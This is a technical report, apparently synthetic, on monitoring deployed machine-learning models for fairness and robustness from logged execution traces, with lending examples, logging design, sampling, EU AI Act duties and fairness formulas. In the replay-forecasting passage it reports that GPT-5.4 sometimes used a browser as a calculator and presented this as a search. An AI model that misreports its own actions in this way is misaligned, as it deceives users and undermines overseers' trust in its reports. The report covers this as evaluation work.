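# Monitoring the Fairness and Robustness of Deployed Machine-Learning Models from Execution Traces

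## What it means to monitor a deployed model from its traces

Monitoring a deployed machine-learning model from its traces means recording the inputs it receives and the outputs it returns, and computing from that record, as it grows, how well the model meets a requirement. The requirement may be fairness between groups of people, or robustness, meaning that small differences in the input do not cause large differences in the output.

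For example, a lender might use a model to decide loan applications. The model takes an applicant's features (income, credit score, years in the present job) and returns an approval or a refusal. Every applicant belongs to group A or group B, depending on a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, called the *group attribute*. Months or years later, the lender learns whether the people it approved repaid. This is the *outcome label*, and it is never available for refused applicants. Lending is a common example in the field. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a bank with the same two groups, and in one version the monitor receives each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score.

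### Trace records and execution traces

The word "trace" has three established uses, and anyone who moves between research papers and software manuals will meet all of them.

*Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) defines an execution trace as a pair consisting of one data point given to the model and the prediction it returned. In an example from a model that helps courts estimate bail, the input describes a 27-year-old Latino man with no past offence, and the output is a bail of $10,000.

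In runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running systems against specifications, a trace is a whole sequence of events. The sequence may be finite or infinite, but at any moment an observer has only its finite beginning (Bollig, *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes, 2026).

Software engineers use "trace" in yet another sense. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open-source toolkit for instrumenting software, defines a trace as the path of one request through an application. A trace consists of spans, each a unit of work with a start and end time. All its spans carry the same trace ID, and each one except the root identifies its parent, so they form a tree. The lender's tree might have a root span for the whole loan application, with child spans for fetching the credit file, calling the model and sending the letter.

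In this report, a *trace record* is one logged call to the model, with its input, its output, and whatever else the lender stored, such as the time or the model version. An *execution trace* is the time-ordered sequence of trace records from one deployed model. Anisetti and colleagues use "execution trace" for what this report calls a trace record. An OpenTelemetry trace may contain the data for a trace record, along with much else. The order of the records matters because a lender that favoured group A until June and group B afterwards could show equal approval rates for the year, and only the sequence would reveal the two periods of favouritism.

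### Properties and their scores

The task of the lender's model is to separate applicants who will repay from those who will not. A *non-functional property* is a quality of how the model behaves, as distinct from that task, such as fairness, robustness or privacy. Anisetti and colleagues define such a property as a pair, p = (p̂, S), where p̂ is a name from a shared vocabulary and S is a *score function*, a rule that turns trace records into a real number expressing how far the model has the property.

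Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) argue in a companion article, *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, that for machine learning, the definition of a property such as robustness must include the method of verifying it. Their example is a malware detector that must withstand attackers who disguise their software. The detector's robustness depends on which disguises the tester tries, so the definition must specify how to create them.

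For the bail model, the score function named "fairness" starts from one trace record, here that of the 27-year-old man. It generates inputs that cover every combination of gender and race, sends each one to the model, and computes the variance of the predicted bails. A higher variance means less fairness. If the four combinations of two genders and two races gave bails of $10,000, $10,000, $10,000 and $12,000, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would be about $870.

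A variance of zero is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because the generated inputs change only the man's race. A model that does not use race but relies heavily on postcode would have zero variance, and could still set higher bail for one race than for another.

That example mixes two ideas of fairness. *Group fairness* compares rates between groups. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between the approval rates of A and B applicants, and the *equal opportunity difference* is the same gap measured only among applicants who merited a loan. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar decisions. A lender can satisfy either idea and fail the other. It could approve the same share of each group while deciding almost at random between near-identical applicants, or it could treat similar applicants alike and still approve fewer people from B, if incomes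 in B are lower.

*Input-output robustness* requires that inputs within a set distance of each other receive outputs within a set distance of each other. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) treats individual fairness as the special case in which the inputs describe people. Another case is the requirement that an image classifier give the same label when a few pixels change.

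### Monitors, tests and proofs

A *monitor* is a program that reads the execution trace as it grows and reports a score, an interval or an alarm. The monitors in *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) return an interval that contains the true fairness value with high confidence. Clemont, the tool of Gupta and colleagues, raises an alarm when a new decision conflicts with an earlier one on a similar input, and lists the earlier cases for a person to review. Neither kind of monitor changes the model's decisions. Cano and colleagues use the term *enforcer* for a program that overrides decisions to keep a score within a target range.

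*Passive monitoring* scores only the calls that users made and sends the model nothing. A *probe* is an input that the monitor makes and sends to the model to see how it answers. The bail score depends on probes, which is how it gets a number out of a single record. (Runtime verification has a looser usage. A working-group report by Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, calls a monitor's reaction passive when it has little or no influence on the running system, and a monitor that sends probes can meet that description too.)

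Passive monitoring needs only a model's records, so even an outsider can do it without the live connection that probing requires. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) examined the content-moderation decisions that the Google Play Store reported to a public EU database for December 2025, and compared the share of moderation handled by automated systems in different languages. For Italian and English, the share stayed above 90% all month. For German, it varied widely, often falling below 80% and coming close to 100% at weekends. A monthly average would have hidden this weekend pattern, although the records alone do not show its cause.

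Monitoring serves a different purpose from testing before release and from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system can never violate a property.

| | Testing before release | Formal verification | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A sample of inputs that the developer chose | All inputs or executions that a description of the system allows | The calls that took place, plus any probes |
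| When | Before release | Usually before release | Throughout service |
| Access it needs | The model and test data | The model's internals or a precise description of it | Inputs and outputs |

Proof gives the strongest result where it is feasible. Gupta and colleagues work out how a model's robustness on all inputs relates to violations in its execution traces. If a model is robust on every possible pair of inputs, none of its traces contains a violation. A trace without violations doesn't prove that the model is robust on all inputs, because the model could still fail on inputs it hasn't received. A single violating pair is enough to disprove it.

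The same researchers report that verification methods usually fail on networks with more than 1,000 neurons. Their own monitors handled models with more than 350 million parameters, because comparing inputs and outputs takes no more work when the network is larger. They also found that training a model for robustness beforehand reduced violations significantly but still left a considerable number, which is a good reason to combine such training with monitoring. For conventional software, Ahrendt and colleagues add that a proof often concerns a model of the system, and the implementation may behave slightly differently.

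### Why a model that passed its tests can fail in use

A test result holds for the model, the inputs and the population of the day of the test, and each of these can change.

Changed inputs are the most familiar cause. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, hospital patients' characteristics and symptoms changed so much that a sepsis-warning model issued 43% more alerts and its operators temporarily disabled it (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*). In the lender's case, a credit bureau might start leaving a field blank for people with short credit histories. If most of those people belong to group B, approvals for B may fall even though nobody has changed the model. Changed inputs can also reduce robustness if more applicants fall close to the line between approval and refusal, where a small difference flips the decision.

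The model itself may change, and a lender that buys predictions as a service may never learn of it. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) found significant shifts in 12 of the 36 cases of commercial prediction services it investigated, and on several datasets the predictions had become significantly worse. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such shifts. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset that follows commercial services over several years, includes an Amazon sentiment-analysis service that changed about 10% of its predictions on a set of film reviews while its accuracy changed by only about 1%. If a lender's model changed in the same way, the effect on fairness would depend on which applicants' predictions changed.

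*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many applications build on. It found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for instance, has offered several successive versions of its model under one name since May 2024.

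A change in the population can shift one fairness measure and leave another unchanged. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift (2026)* proves that when the share of positive outcomes changes within a group, but people with a given outcome look the same as before, some fairness criteria still hold exactly for an unchanged classifier while others can drift. Suppose a factory closes and fewer of the lender's applicants in group B can repay. The model still approves the same share of those who would repay, so the equal opportunity difference does not change. But those applicants are now a smaller part of group B. If the model approves them at a higher rate than those who would default, B's overall approval rate falls and the demographic parity difference changes.

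Measuring how much drift occurs in practice is harder, because it requires years of records with outcomes attached. Davis and colleagues trained models on 2013 data from US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then evaluated the models every quarter through 2023, on more than 1.7 million cases in total. The models they did not update were more accurate for women than for men from the start, and this gap widened for all three outcomes. Since those models never changed, the widening must have come from changes in the patients or the data.

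Updating the models did not reliably correct the accuracy gap between men and women. It returned the gap to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and made no difference for pneumonia. One gap narrowed because the pneumonia model's risk estimates for men got worse, which brought them closer in quality to those for women. The researchers call the study exploratory, and women made up only about 9% of the cases, so the size of any one gap is less certain than the finding that gaps change over time.

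### Where the practice comes from

The idea of a monitor comes from runtime verification, a field that grew out of a workshop established in 2001. Runtime verification rigorously checks one run of a system when checking all possible runs is infeasible. Its traditional monitors are finite automata that follow the order of events and can detect, for example, that a program has written to a file after closing it. Monitoring fairness requires statistics instead, because no single loan decision can violate a rule about approval rates. Henzinger and colleagues credit Albarghouthi and co-workers with the seminal framework for monitoring fairness in running programs. Newer tools are easier to use. For example, FairMon, by Baumeister and colleagues, lets a user state demographic parity in one line that closely follows its formula.

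The practice of attaching evidence to a named property comes from software certification. An authority specifies the property, the system to examine and how to collect the evidence, and an accredited laboratory collects it. *Rethinking Certification* traces the practice from the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s, to applications assembled automatically from online services. Those applications could use different services at each execution, so a single round of tests was no longer enough, and certifiers had to monitor and re-verify them in operation. The ASSERT4SOA project of 2012 led this change. Machine learning raises the same difficulty, because a model's behaviour depends on its training data and changes with retraining.

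Teams that run machine learning in production began monitoring models as part of maintaining them. Operators of ordinary software watch response times, error rates and availability. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do well on all of these measures, and return technically valid answers, while its accuracy or fairness deteriorates. Teams therefore added checks on data quality, drift and the predictions themselves. There is little evidence that these checks work. Of the 78 sources in the review that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, also reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

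## Capturing the traces

Before the lender can evaluate its approval model, it needs a record of the model's calls. It could make this record in any of the several programs that handle a loan application. The application software collects the applicant's answers and credit file. A transformation step turns these into the numbers the model expects, and a *model server*, the program that runs the model, returns a score. The application software then compares the score with a threshold, and an underwriter may override the result.

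### Where to record a call

| Place | What it captures | What it misses | Delay it adds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | The applicant, the raw answers, the threshold, the final decision | Other applications' calls to the same model; any transformation on the server | Negligible for a write to memory; a network round trip if the application waits for a remote database | Application developers |
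| A wrapper around the model | The exact input, the score, the model version | Overrides; the applicant's identity, unless the caller passes it on | The same as inside the application | The machine-learning team |
| The model server's logger | Requests to that server and its responses | Everything before and after the call | Little, if it sends copies in the background | The platform team or cloud provider |
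| A proxy or gateway in front of the server | Traffic from every application that goes through it | Calls that bypass it; any transformation on the server | One more network hop | The platform or security team |
| The operating system | Bytes that programs exchange, files they open, processes they start | What the bytes mean; most encrypted content; calls inside a single process | Small per event, but it grows with traffic | Whoever administers the machine |

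A wrapper is a function that takes the same arguments as the model, calls the model, and stores the arguments and the result before returning the result. It gives the most faithful record of what the model computed. But it runs in the same process as the model, so a badly written wrapper can crash and stop the predictions too.

Many model servers have a built-in logger. KServe, an open-source server, can send a copy of each request and response to an address the operator chooses. Both copies carry the same identifier, so the recipient can match them. The Data Capture feature in Amazon's SageMaker saves a chosen percentage of requests and responses to the customer's cloud storage. It stops capturing when disk use is high to avoid delaying predictions, so the record has gaps at the busiest times.

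A gateway is most useful when the lender buys predictions from a vendor, because the lender then has no access to the wrapper or the server. Recording in the operating system is a last resort for software that nobody can modify. On Linux, eBPF can run small programs inside the operating system's core whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program sending data. The recorder must reassemble the bytes into requests. If the traffic is encrypted, it must also attach to the encryption library to read the data before encryption.

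The lender cannot capture everything it needs at a single point in the system. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring is concentrated on the step from prepared input to model output, and that none of their 94 sources covered an entire production system. They warn that errors in data preparation can go undetected into a model that is working correctly. A recorder at the model would capture the faulty input but not how the error arose.

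The other choice is whether the application waits until the record is safely stored before it continues. Recording in the background adds almost no delay, but a crash destroys any records still in memory. A service that ranks advertisements thousands of times a second may have to accept that risk, but a lender making a few hundred decisions a day can wait, since no applicant will notice a few extra milliseconds. The lender's safest course is to save the record in the same database transaction as the decision, so that neither can exist without the other, and to keep the model server's log as a check.

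### What one record should hold

The bail score of Anisetti and colleagues builds its own probes, so it needs only an input and a prediction. The lender needs more fields to compare groups, track versions and add outcomes later. The table shows a record for one applicant from group B who left the income box blank.

| Field | Value for this applicant | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | R-000412, first attempt | Matching records from different places; finding duplicates |
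| Time | 9 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Ordering the execution trace |
| Version | Model 7.2, transformation 31, threshold 0.60 | Connecting a change in the score to a change in the system |
| Input as the model received it | Income 38,000; credit score 655; 2 years in present job | Comparing similar inputs; repeating the call |
| Output and score | Refuse; 0.57 probability of repayment | Scoring the model |
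| Final decision | Approve; underwriter 17; 10 March; pay slip supplied | Scoring the lender's decisions as a whole |
| Key to the group attribute | P-88213 | Looking up group B in a separate, restricted table |
| Key to the outcome | Loan account LN-5520 | Adding repayment or default later |
| Sampling probability | 1 | Reweighting, if the lender keeps only some records |

The application software creates the request identifier and passes it to every later program. The transformation fills the empty income box with 38,000, the median income of past applicants. The model returns 0.57, which is below the threshold, so the system automatically refuses the loan. The next day the applicant sends a pay slip showing an income of 46,000, and an underwriter approves the loan.

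This applicant counts as a refusal when the lender evaluates the model, and as an approval when the lender evaluates its own conduct. This choice can meaningfully change the measured disparity. Suppose the lender logs 1,000 model decisions, in which the model approved 480 of 800 applicants from A (60%) and 100 of 200 from B (50%), a demographic parity difference of 10 percentage points. If underwriters then approved 10 of the refused B applicants and changed nothing else, the difference in final decisions would be 5 points, but a monitor that reads only the model server's log would still report 10.

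The record should include the score as well as the yes-or-no output. Approval rates can stay level while one group's scores drift towards the threshold, and the lender can detect this only from the scores. The version field should cover the model, the transformation and the threshold, because a change to any of them can change decisions. If a vendor doesn't disclose its model version, the lender should store whatever identifier comes back with each response, although *Silent Updates* found with DeepSeek that one name can cover several successive models.

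Some facts about a loan decision arrive after the lender first records it. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Monitoring for Responsible Machine Learning using Model-driven Engineering*, contrast button clicks, which a monitor can receive almost at once, with loan repayments, which take much longer. The lender should therefore add the override and the outcome as new entries under the same identifier, each with its own time, and leave the original entry unchanged. Overwriting the original would make it impossible to reconstruct what data the monitor had on 9 March.

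Keeping the group attribute in a separate table limits who can read it, and the law restricts its use however it is stored. Removing names doesn't make the remaining record anonymous, because a date, an income and a job history may be enough to identify someone in a small town.

### Sampling without losing a small group

At a few kilobytes each, 1,000 loan records take up a few megabytes, so the lender has no reason to discard any. Sampling is necessary when traffic is heavy or inputs are large, such as images or long documents. The 1,000 loans can still show what is lost by sampling.

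If the lender keeps a random tenth of its records, it will have about 80 from A and 20 from B. The *standard error* of B's approval rate, the typical size of the error due to chance, is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. That is larger than the 10-point gap the lender wants to measure.

The remedy is to sample each group at its own rate. Keeping one in 16 records from A and one in four from B gives about 50 of each. This reduces the standard error of the gap between the groups from 12.4 points to 9.9 with the same amount of storage. Keeping all 1,000 records would reduce the error to 3.9, so even a well-designed sample loses a lot of precision.

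The new sample no longer has the same mix of groups as the lender's applicants. It would contain about 30 approvals from A and 25 from B, for an overall approval rate of 55%, when the true rate is 58%. To correct this, each record gets a weight *w* equal to one divided by its probability of being kept, and the estimated rate is

Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Records from A have a weight of 16 and records from B a weight of 4, which gives (30 × 16 + 25 × 4) / (50 × 16 + 50 × 4) = 58%. This is why the record has a field for the sampling probability. Without it, a change in the sampling rate would be indistinguishable from a change in the applicants.

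Approval rates within a group need no weights when the sampling rate depends only on the group, but they do when it also depends on the decision. For example, an engineer investigating complaints might keep every refusal and a tenth of the approvals. The sample would then contain all 100 of group B's refusals but only about 10 of its 100 approvals, giving an apparent approval rate of 9%. Weighting each sampled approval by 10 restores the true rate of 50%.

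When the recorder can't look up the group during the call, as is often the case, the lender can store a short entry for every call, with the identifier, version, score and decision. After looking up the groups, it can sample only the bulky inputs. If several recorders sample independently, they will keep different calls. To keep the same ones, they can each compute the same hash of the request identifier, which gives an effectively random number, and keep the calls whose number falls below a fixed cut-off.

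Sampling especially harms checks that compare pairs of similar applicants. If the lender keeps each record independently with a probability of one in ten, it keeps both members of a pair only one time in a hundred. A monitor for individual fairness or robustness should receive every call, even if the lender stores only some afterwards.

### Missing, repeated and altered records

Records lost by accident do more harm than records left out by a sampling plan, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be lost. Suppose the program writes its log entry after sending the decision letter, and a fault in the refusal template sometimes stops the program before it writes the entry. If 40 of the 100 refusals in group B are lost this way, B's approval rate in the log becomes 100 out of 160, or 62.5%, and B appears to do better than group A.

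Nothing in the surviving 960 records shows that anything is wrong. The lender can find the fault by comparing the log's count for each group and decision with an independent count, such as the one in its loan system. A total that is only 4% short might not alarm anyone, but if 40% of one group's refusals are missing, the monitor should not report a score at all. Deliberate falsification is harder to catch, since the same person may be able to change both counts.

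Duplicates usually come from retries. If the application receives no answer within a few seconds, it sends the request again, and the server may process and log both requests. If that happens to 50 of the approved applicants in group B, the log contains 150 approvals out of 250 decisions for B. B's approval rate in the log is then 60%, the same as A's, so the log no longer reveals the gap between the groups.

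To prevent this, the application should reuse the request identifier when it retries and increase only the attempt number. The monitor then counts each identifier once. It should not delete records just because their contents are identical, since two applicants can have the same income, credit score and years in the job. The extra attempts are still worth storing, even though they aren't counted. If one request gets a score of 0.57 and then 0.63, either the model's output varies or its version changed between attempts.

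The most common mistake with inputs is to confuse the applicant's answers with the numbers the model received. The applicant in the example left the income box blank, but the model received 38,000. A log made before the transformation would contain the blank, so a robustness check that used it would compare inputs the model never received. In a log made afterwards, this applicant would look the same as someone who really earns 38,000. The lender needs the raw answers to discover whether people in group B leave the box blank more often.

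Reconstructing the model's input later from the raw answers is unreliable, because the median income may have changed to 39,500 by then and the credit file may have new entries. The lender should therefore store the transformed input at the time of the call and keep the raw answers under the same identifier. On KServe, the transformation can run as a separate component, and the operator can attach a logger to both that component and the model.

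### Agents that take several steps

A language-model *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, using the result of each to decide on the next. A single input and output are not enough to describe its behaviour. Naveed and colleagues list problems that the final response can hide, including loops, unnecessary or invalid tool calls, half-finished tasks, and unsafe actions that led to correct answers.

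Suppose the lender has an agent prepare applications. The agent reads the form, fetches the credit file, asks for missing documents, calls the approval model and drafts the letter. If it asks applicants from B for extra documents more often, some of them will give up before the approval model runs. A log of the approval model's calls can't show this, because those applicants never appear in it.

The record therefore needs one entry per step, all with the same run identifier. The entry for a language model's response contains the full text the model received (including instructions and retrieved documents), the response, and the model's version and settings. The entry for a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments, the result and any error. Each entry also records the step that caused it, so the entries form a tree like an OpenTelemetry trace. When steps run on several machines, these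 links show the order more reliably than timestamps, because the machines' clocks may not match.

A gateway can capture calls to the language model but will miss calls to a tool that runs on the agent's own machine. The application's code is usually the best place to record both kinds of call. When the lender samples traces, it should keep or discard whole runs, because scattered steps can't show why the agent acted as it did. It should also count one decision per application, even if the agent called the approval model three times.

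### Why the record is incomplete in practice

For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' accounts of these difficulties. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts, and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into themes.

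Participants described logging across distributed infrastructure as difficult. When the parts of a system run on separate machines, each part produces its own log, and someone has to combine them. One of the papers adds that nobody can record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant, because messages take time to travel. The lender has a small version of this problem when it joins the application's log to the model server's.

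Visibility is limited mostly by who holds the information. Model developers often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't see what an outside application does with their data. Staff may also use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record. Privacy further restricts what these parties can share. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully pass on without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even if an incident report omits names, its timestamps and activity details could help someone identify a user.

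The evidence shows that these problems exist, but not how common they are. The organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, recorded none of the sessions, and worked from notes, chat logs and shared documents. Operational monitoring, the topic that included fragmented logging, accounted for a relatively small share of the remarks. Rao and colleagues focused on generative AI, though they consider their findings relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

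### Legal duties to keep logs in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* systems, which include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, so a lender that builds and uses its own model is both.

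Article 12 lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for a credit model. For biometric identification, the log must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends an inference log with information about each call to meet all three purposes of Article 12. The guide also recommends recording training experiments and data versions, so that an engineer can trace a bad output back to the data behind the model.

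Three other articles govern what happens to the logs:

- *Article 19*, in activeMind.legal's text, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers. They must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.
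- *Article 72*, in SpringLex's 2024 text, requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in order to evaluate whether it still complies.

Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documents that EU financial services law already requires. If they meet that law's rules on internal governance, they also satisfy the deployer's duty to monitor.

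The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. One stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

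It is less clear when Article 72 applies, because the postponement doesn't mention its chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to certain systems in regulated products. It can have little effect on a credit model before December 2027, because the rules that classify the model as high-risk and the requirements that the provider must check start only then. The amendment also dropped a planned binding template for the provider's monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

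A system already in service on the starting date is exempt from the act's high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that replaces its model in 2028 will therefore probably need compliant logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Six months is too short a retention period for measuring fairness in lending. The lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and if it has deleted the record by then, it can't compute the equal opportunity difference. It needs to keep records until outcomes are known, within the limits of data protection law. Where those limits rule out keeping full inputs that long, the lender may still be able to justify keeping a smaller record of the version, score, decision and keys.

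## Writing a property as a score over traces

A group-fairness score compares counts between groups. Over the lender's next 1,000 decisions, the model approved 480 of the 800 applicants from group A (60%) and 104 of the 200 from group B (52%). Whether that is fair depends on which of several possible rates the lender compares.

### Formulas for group fairness

Let D be the decision (1 for an approval), G the group, and Y the outcome (1 if the applicant repays, or would have repaid). The common scores use three rates for each group g:

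- a(g) = P(D = 1 | G = g), the approval rate
- t(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), the approval rate among people who would repay, or *true positive rate*
- f(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), the approval rate among people who would default, or *false positive rate*

| Score | Formula | Record fields it needs | Value for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | a(A) − a(B) | Decision, group | 8 points |
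| Demographic parity ratio | a(B) / a(A) | Decision, group | 0.87 |
| Conditional parity difference | a(A) − a(B) among records that share a chosen factor | Decision, group, that factor | 0 (by loan size) |
| Equal opportunity difference | t(A) − t(B) | Decision, group, outcome | 0 |
| Equalized odds | The larger of the gaps in t and in f | Decision, group, outcome | 4 points |

The last two values depend on whether each applicant would repay, which the lender never learns for people it refuses. We assume for now that it does know, and that 500 applicants from A and 100 from B would repay. The model approved 450 of the 500 and 90 of the 100, which is 90% of each. Among people who would default, it approved 30 of 300 in A (10%) and 14 of 100 in B (14%). If the lender tolerates a gap of 5 points, the model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity on this trace.

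Adjusting the model can improve one score and worsen another. If the model approved only 10% of defaulters in B, as it does in A, equalized odds would hold exactly. But B's approval rate would fall to 50%, and the demographic parity difference would grow to 10 points, because 62.5% of applicants in A would repay and only 50% in B. When groups repay at different rates, a model can satisfy both criteria exactly only by approving repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes it useless for lending.

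A small difference can also come with a ratio far from 1. At approval rates of 12% and 6%, the difference is only 6 points but the ratio is 0.5. The ratio, which Henzinger and colleagues call *disparate impact*, also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. Dividing approval rates of 52% by 60% gives 0.87, while dividing the corresponding refusal rates, 40% by 48%, gives 0.83. The difference is 8 points in both cases.

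Conditional parity compares the groups only among similar cases. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of a university where men and women apply to different departments. The university as a whole can seem unfair even though each department is fair. The lender's trace could contain the same pattern. Suppose the model approves 70% of small loans and 30% of large ones in both groups. If 600 of the 800 applicants from A but only 110 of the 200 from B ask for small loans, the overall approval rates are 60% for A and 52% for B.

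Whoever writes the rule has to choose the factor in advance, and a bad choice can hide discrimination. If the lender's website steers people from B towards large loans, a comparison by loan size removes the effect that the monitor should detect.

### Logged calls, replays and probes

All the scores in the table can be computed from logged calls alone, with little overhead beyond storage and a lookup of each applicant's group. They describe what happened to real applicants, but they can't show what another model would have decided about the same people, or how this model would treat people who haven't applied.

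*Replay* addresses the first of these gaps. The lender runs its logged inputs through a copy of the model, usually an older version or a proposed replacement. Suppose version 7.3 would approve 480 applicants from A, as before, but only 92 from B. The approval gap on the same inputs rises from 8 points to 14, so the increase comes from the new version rather than a change in who applied. The lender must run every input a second time, and it needs a copy of the model, which a vendor may not provide.

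A credit model that computes its answer only from stored numbers can be replayed exactly. Conversations are harder to replay, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, therefore replayed only the first messages of stored ChatGPT conversations. They gave the user a different name and looked for answers that varied with the gender or race the name suggested.

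Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether replay could forecast misbehaviour. They kept real conversations up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and estimated how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate later measured, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

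Some forecasts were far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and live environments, such as how tools respond. The lender would have a similar problem if its model fetched a credit file during the call and the log omitted its contents.

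*Probes* go to the live model and can show how it treats inputs that no applicant has sent. A fixed set sent every morning can also reveal that a vendor has changed its model. The bail-variance score of Anisetti and colleagues uses probes to vary one person's gender and race. A monitor in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) starts from real inputs, searches for the synthetic input with the worst fairness score, and reports that score instead of an average.

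Probes cost money if the vendor charges for each call, and they can have side effects. A probe sent through the lender's whole application system might order a credit report or post a letter. The logger must also mark every probe, or the monitor will count invented applicants in the approval rates. Some probes will describe impossible people, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's answers to these are little evidence of how it treats real people.

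### From a formula to a running monitor

To turn a formula into a monitor, someone has to write a program that collects the records for each applicant, keeps the counts and compares the result with a limit. With a *specification language*, the user writes only the rule, and a general-purpose program does the collecting, counting and comparing.

RTLola is one such language. It treats data as *streams*, which are sequences of values that arrive over time. Input streams carry the fields of each record, output streams hold values computed from them, and a *trigger* raises an alarm when its condition becomes true. FairMon, which Baumeister and colleagues released in September 2026, adds operators for conditional probability to RTLola. The lender's rule then takes three lines:

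```
input approved : Bool
input in_b : Bool
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: in_b) - approved.prob(given: ¬in_b)) > 0.1
```

The expression `approved.prob(given: in_b)` is B's approval rate, a(B). The program can compute it from just two counts, the applicants from B and the approvals among them, and can update both as each record arrives without rereading the log. The limit is 10 points, so the lender's gap of 8 raises no alarm. By default, `prob` uses the entire history. Adding `over: 30d` limits it to the last 30 days.

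Early in a trace, the rates jump about. If the model approves the first three applicants from A and refuses the first from B, the gap is 100 points. To prevent a false alarm, the user can supply a *prior* γ, which is a guess at the rate, and a *confidence* κ, which works like a number of imaginary records that support the guess. The estimated rate becomes

(approvals + γκ) / (applicants + κ).

With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, the two early rates become 15/27 (56%) and 12/25 (48%), and the trigger does not fire. After all 1,000 decisions, the prior hardly matters, and the estimated gap is 7.9 percentage points.

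Giving both groups the same prior assumes at the start that there is no gap, so it delays real alarms as well as false ones. Baumeister and colleagues used these values of γ and κ in a simulation of a company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women. The monitor raised alarms continuously only after about 85 time steps. It raised no alarms for a company that hired 50% of each group.

They also simulated admissions to university seminars, with 100 applicants in each run. With κ at 80, the monitor raised 187 times as many alarms when places went to random applicants as when an algorithm equalised acceptance rates between the groups. With κ at 30, it raised only about six times as many. The researchers treat a large contrast as desirable. But random selection favours neither group on average, so a lender might consider many of the extra alarms false.

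Rules that depend on outcomes known only later are harder to write. COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and US courts have used it in setting bail and sentences. Baumeister and colleagues (2025) needed 30 lines and seven output streams to write the true-positive half of equalized odds for COMPAS. Their rule counted the days since each defendant's assessment and recorded any new offence. On day 730, it added the defendant to their group's totals, computed the share of the group's reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated above 6 (high risk), and compared the highest group's share with the lowest.

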